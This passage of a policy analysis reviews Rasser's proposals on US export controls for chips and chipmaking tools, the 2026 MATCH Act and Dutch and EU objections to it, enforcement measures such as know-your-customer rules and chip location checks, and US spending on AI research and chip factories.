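To close this gap by law, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the bill covers immersion machines and support for those already in China. Support includes repairs, software updates and training. Allies that did not match US controls within 150 days would face American controls on their own equipment. BIS had exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its 2024 rule on foreign-made machines.

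Chinese companies have upgraded older ASML machines, which need regular maintenance. The case for the bill is that a ban on servicing could gradually reduce these machines' output, while a ban on new sales would leave them running.

Dutch companies have more at stake than they did in 2022. China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, or €9.52 billion, roughly double its share when Rasser and Wolf wrote. The company expects about 20 percent in 2026. These figures come from *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that draws on ASML's annual report and Reuters. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. This is probably near the upper limit, since it would be most of ASML's 2025 sales in China, and the bill targets particular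 machines and factories.

By June, Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice to discuss the MATCH Act. In November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill and wanted to make its own export control decisions. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" in early December. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

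The dispute has spread to the rest of the EU, whose trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". A French minister said the EU could use any of its instruments if the bill passed. This gives some support to Schaake's 2020 objection. The EU has no vote in Rasser's first plan and is not on his 2023 list, but the Dutch government has turned to it for help against American pressure.

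Šefčovič also said there was "no leakage" from European controls. That may be true of illegal exports, but it doesn't address the American concern about machines that ASML sold legally and Chinese factories have since improved.

The MATCH Act could become law soon. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders in both chambers have agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The MATCH Act is apparently one of the three. On 4 December Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress.

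The bill follows the sequence Rasser warned about in 2023, with American legislators deciding what to control and allies responding afterwards. His warning was about that way of working in general and came three years before the bill, so it is not a judgement on the bill. Unlike the Biden administration's approach in 2022, the bill sets a deadline and a penalty. The penalty might align allies' rules faster than negotiation would. But the controls also need allied governments to share information, investigate companies and update the rules as technology changes, and resentful governments may do these things less well.

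### Whether views of China must converge first

Rasser told the commission that coordinated policies will be "sporadic and difficult to achieve" until allies come closer to the American assessment of the security threat from China. He wanted members of Congress as well as officials to explain the reasoning behind US policy to them.

In 2023, Rasser saw signs that allied governments were moving toward similar controls. Japan's new security strategy described China as an unprecedented strategic challenge, and the president of the European Commission had called for a new approach to Beijing. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said she wanted as many democratic countries as possible to join in export restrictions.

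This explains the 2022 dispute better than the 2026 one. Šefčovič says the EU shares the goal of keeping advanced technology from being misused. European governments now object mainly to Washington deciding for them and to the cost. Agreement about China may therefore be necessary but not enough. Rasser could fairly reply that the agreement is still shallow, because a Dutch government that saw the servicing of older machines as a serious danger could restrict it without waiting for Congress.

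American policy has also made the case for controls harder to explain to allies. In 2022 US officials could say they had restricted their own companies first. Since then Washington has approved exports of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China, and allies can reasonably ask why it is too dangerous to repair Dutch machines there if the US considers it safe to sell American chips. The same package in Congress would stop sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which could partly remove this objection.

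## Enforcing the controls and investing at home

In his 2023 testimony, Rasser divided US technology strategy into three tasks: promote, protect and partner. He took them from a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave in September 2022 at a summit held by SCSP, which Rasser later joined. Promoting means paying for research and education and admitting skilled immigrants. Protecting means controlling exports and limiting investment. Partnering means working with allies, which Rasser wanted to do through his proposed technology alliance.

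Export controls can slow China down, but they don't speed up American research, and they cost American companies money. Rasser described that cost in CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019), a plan for US policy on AI written with Megan Lamberth, Ainikki Riikonen, Chelsea Guo, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Chip equipment makers use profits from today's machines to develop the next ones, and Chinese factories had accounted for much of the industry's recent growth. A ban on sales to China could therefore weaken the American lead unless public money replaced some of the lost revenue. When enforcement is poor, companies that follow the rules lose sales and China gets the goods anyway.

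### A stronger Commerce Department

Rasser told the commission that the Commerce Department should be Congress's highest priority because BIS had too little money and staff for its growing role. He also wanted to widen its mission from export controls to protecting technology supply chains in general. His model was the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which works on both economic policy and national security.

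He asked Congress to make Commerce a member of the US intelligence community. Commerce officials could already see classified reports, but the department had no full analysis office. An assistant secretary would lead the new office, and one of its main jobs would be to study the long-term economic effects of export controls. Such studies could have helped with the satellite controls, whose cost Commerce surveyed only after more than a decade.

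For work abroad, Rasser proposed a special envoy for export controls, based at either Commerce or the State Department, and a corps of "tech diplomats". The diplomats would also negotiate research agreements and exchanges of skilled people. State already had regional technology officers and Commerce had digital attachés, so he was partly asking to expand existing roles.

Congress has since raised BIS's budget from $191 million for 2024 to about $235 million for 2026. The budget is still small compared with the trade BIS oversees. Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in a single quarter of 2026 were worth ten times as much. At the end of 2025, Commerce was still outside the intelligence community, and Congress had not created the special envoy's post.

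The White House had already decided to allow chip sales, so more staff would not have settled the argument over them in 2026. With better intelligence, officials might have learned more about the buyers, but they would still have had to carry out the president's policy.

### Checking who rents the chips

Rasser proposed stronger "know-your-customer" rules to make it harder for Chinese companies to rent the chips they could not import. These rules would be like those that make banks check who is opening an account. He wanted Congress, the White House and industry to work out the details together, and he called this a first step.

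Identity checks could only be a first step. Renting the chips was legal, so a provider that discovered its customer was a Chinese AI company could still take the business. The checks matter once another rule bars providers from serving certain customers. Even then, a customer can hide behind a shell company, and the US government has less power over foreign cloud providers than over American ones.

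In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. In January 2026, the Trump administration took up part of the idea by making user screening a condition for buying H200 chips.

The November 2026 licence rule for data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies goes further than Rasser's proposal. It gives Washington leverage over foreign operators, because they want American chips, and gives those operators a reason to find out who their customers are.

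### Smuggling and security features in chips

None of this stops a buyer who lies about where the chips are going. In a 2025 study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Rasser thanked Fist, among others, for shaping his testimony.

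Court cases give firmer numbers but cover only the people who were caught. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips.

Rasser mentioned one possible technical answer, a "kill-switch" that would disable a chip if someone used it without authorisation. He said it still needed much more research to be practical. Congress has since paid more attention to a simpler idea, checking a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring this for advanced chips sold abroad.

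One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the message has to go there and back. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be busy, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip. Officials could still use a missing or late reply to decide which data centres to inspect.

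Nvidia rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That December it said it had developed optional software that could show customers where their chips were. The software may help honest owners keep track of their equipment, but smugglers have no reason to turn it on.

### The investment plans of 2019 and 2021

*The American AI Century* set a target of $25 billion a year in federal spending on AI research by the 2025 financial year. This was five times the 2020 level of about $4 billion for defence and nearly $1 billion for everything else. Rasser and his co-authors thought it affordable, at less than 19 percent of the federal research budget. They wanted the money to go mainly to basic research that might fail, since companies have little reason to pay for it.

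Their plan for skilled workers began with the H-1B, a temporary visa that employers use to hire foreign specialists. In 2018, employers filed 199,000 applications for 85,000 places. The authors wanted Congress to raise the limit, remove it for people with advanced degrees and reserve some visas for small companies. They also proposed a new route for graduate students in AI. A student who passed a security check and promised to work in the United States for ten years would receive a conditional green card that was not tied to one employer. Permanent residence or citizenship would follow after the ten years.

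Universities needed compute as well as people. The cloud computing for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost around $35 million, far beyond most academic budgets. The plan would have expanded public programmes that gave researchers access to cloud computing, and encouraged companies to donate some of their own. The authors preferred to help existing American chip plants buy new tools, because a new advanced plant could cost $20 billion. They wanted allies to share the cost of any new ones.

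Rasser and Lamberth returned to the subject in CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021), which covers technology in general:

| Subject | *The American AI Century* | *Taking the Helm* |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $25 billion a year in federal money for AI by 2025 | Federal spending on all research at 2 percent of economic output by 2030, and total US spending at 4.5 percent |
| Compute for researchers | More access to existing public and commercial systems | A National Research Cloud that pools government computing and data |
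| Skilled immigration | New visa routes for AI specialists | The same routes for technologists in other fields |
| Chips sold to China | Controls should be rare and targeted | Controls should cover manufacturing tools and know-how instead |

The research target had become much larger. Federal research spending was around 0.7 percent of economic output in 2020, and total research spending was just under 3 percent, so the government would have supplied about four-fifths of the increase. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American economy in 2025, the federal share would be $600 billion a year instead of $210 billion. CNAS did not identify a source for that much money.

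Rasser also changed his mind about chips. In January 2021 he and Lamberth wrote that the United States could sell chips to China without harming its security. They thought the sales would bring in revenue and give China less reason to make its own. Less than two years later he approved of the ban on advanced AI chips. The two positions don't fully conflict, since Rasser and Lamberth were thinking mostly of ordinary commercial chips and the ban covered only the most powerful ones. But they made no exception for powerful chips, and critics later used the same argument about China's incentives against the ban.

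Rasser's case for this spending went beyond competition with China. In *The Missing Context in America's Competition with China*, he wrote that "winning" also meant greater prosperity, security and a better society at home.

### What the government paid for

Federal spending fell far short of the $25 billion target. For 2025 the Biden administration requested about $3.3 billion for AI research outside defence, and the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI. Together, these requests roughly equal what the government was spending in 2020. Agencies define AI research differently and the totals leave out secret programmes, but these problems could hardly explain a $20 billion gap.

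The idea had support in Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026. Rasser, in an article for Defense One, described its report as a solid plan and the first part of a national technology strategy. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for $32 billion.

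The United States stayed ahead in AI anyway, largely because companies spent so much. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, many of them data centres. The federal target was evidently not necessary for building the best models. The authors also argued for basic research, citing the transistor and the internet. That argument is harder to judge so soon, because public money for basic research can take decades to pay off.

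Policy on skilled workers moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B applications, which is hardest on the small companies that Rasser and his colleagues wanted to help. Researchers did get some of the compute they needed through the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives academics access to computing and data from public agencies and private companies, much like the cloud proposed in 2021.

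The government did the most for chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion for the industry, including $39 billion in incentives for factories. The $39 billion would have fully paid for only about two of the most expensive plants, so the government covers part of the cost of many projects and companies pay the rest.

In 2023 Rasser named two projects that the incentives had prompted, TSMC's in Arizona and Intel's in Ohio. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 the plant produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. Intel has postponed its first Ohio factory until 2030 or 2031. The Arizona plant is a gain for the United States, which made none of the most advanced chips in 2022, though TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan.

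Unlike the 2019 plan, the law paid mainly for new plants and created no joint consortium with allies. Japan and the European Union set up their own subsidy programmes. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, partly with CHIPS Act grants that had not yet been paid out. Rasser and Lamberth had warned against "picking winners and losers", although they accepted direct help for an industry at a critical moment. Their example was SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 American chip companies that received about $870 million from the Pentagon's research agency from 1987, which industry matched. Owning part of one chipmaker is different because it gives the government an interest in that company doing better than its rivals.

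### His work at SCSP

Rasser wrote all these proposals before he joined SCSP. *National Action Plan for U.S. Leadership in Advanced Manufacturing* (Goldman, Tobin and colleagues, 2024) sets out SCSP's position on factories, but it does not show his views. He is not on the plan's staff list, and Liza Tobin was then senior director for economy, the post he later held. His own public work at SCSP includes the task force with Nvidia on AI and jobs.

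### The AI risks he addresses

Rasser writes mostly about what governments and others might do with AI. In his testimony he cited the official reasons for the October 2022 rule, which were military use and human rights abuses. *Taking the Helm* also warns that armed forces under pressure may use systems they have not tested properly.

The 2019 CNAS plan covers surveillance in the most detail. It describes how Chinese authorities in Xinjiang used facial recognition gates, phone data and genetic records to track Uyghurs, more than a million of whom were in detention camps. Rasser and his co-authors wanted Congress to extend old limits on selling police equipment to China to cover hardware that recognises faces, voices and ways of walking. They also suggested barring American investment in companies that build AI tools for repression, and named SenseTime.

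By 2023 Rasser was also worried that people could use generative AI to design biological and toxin weapons quickly and cheaply. He thought export controls on biotechnology were unlikely to stop this, because the equipment is inexpensive and many universities teach the necessary skills. He recommended monitoring for outbreaks and controlling the AI and computing technology that makes biological data useful. Controls on computing would draw on US leverage over chips, but Rasser did not say how much compute designing such a weapon would require. If a small model were enough, controls on advanced chips would not help much.

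The sections of *The American AI Century* on norms and standards cover safety more broadly, including deliberate misuse, accidents in which AI systems behave unexpectedly, and the effects of AI on politics and the economy. The paper warns that competitors may take "shortcuts on safety" to be first. In response, it proposes a government group to develop tests and guidelines for assessing risk, along with research on safe and explainable AI and cooperation with other countries. It does not propose that the United States slow down, and most of the plan is about keeping the country in front. It also does not discuss the possibility that humans could lose control of AI.
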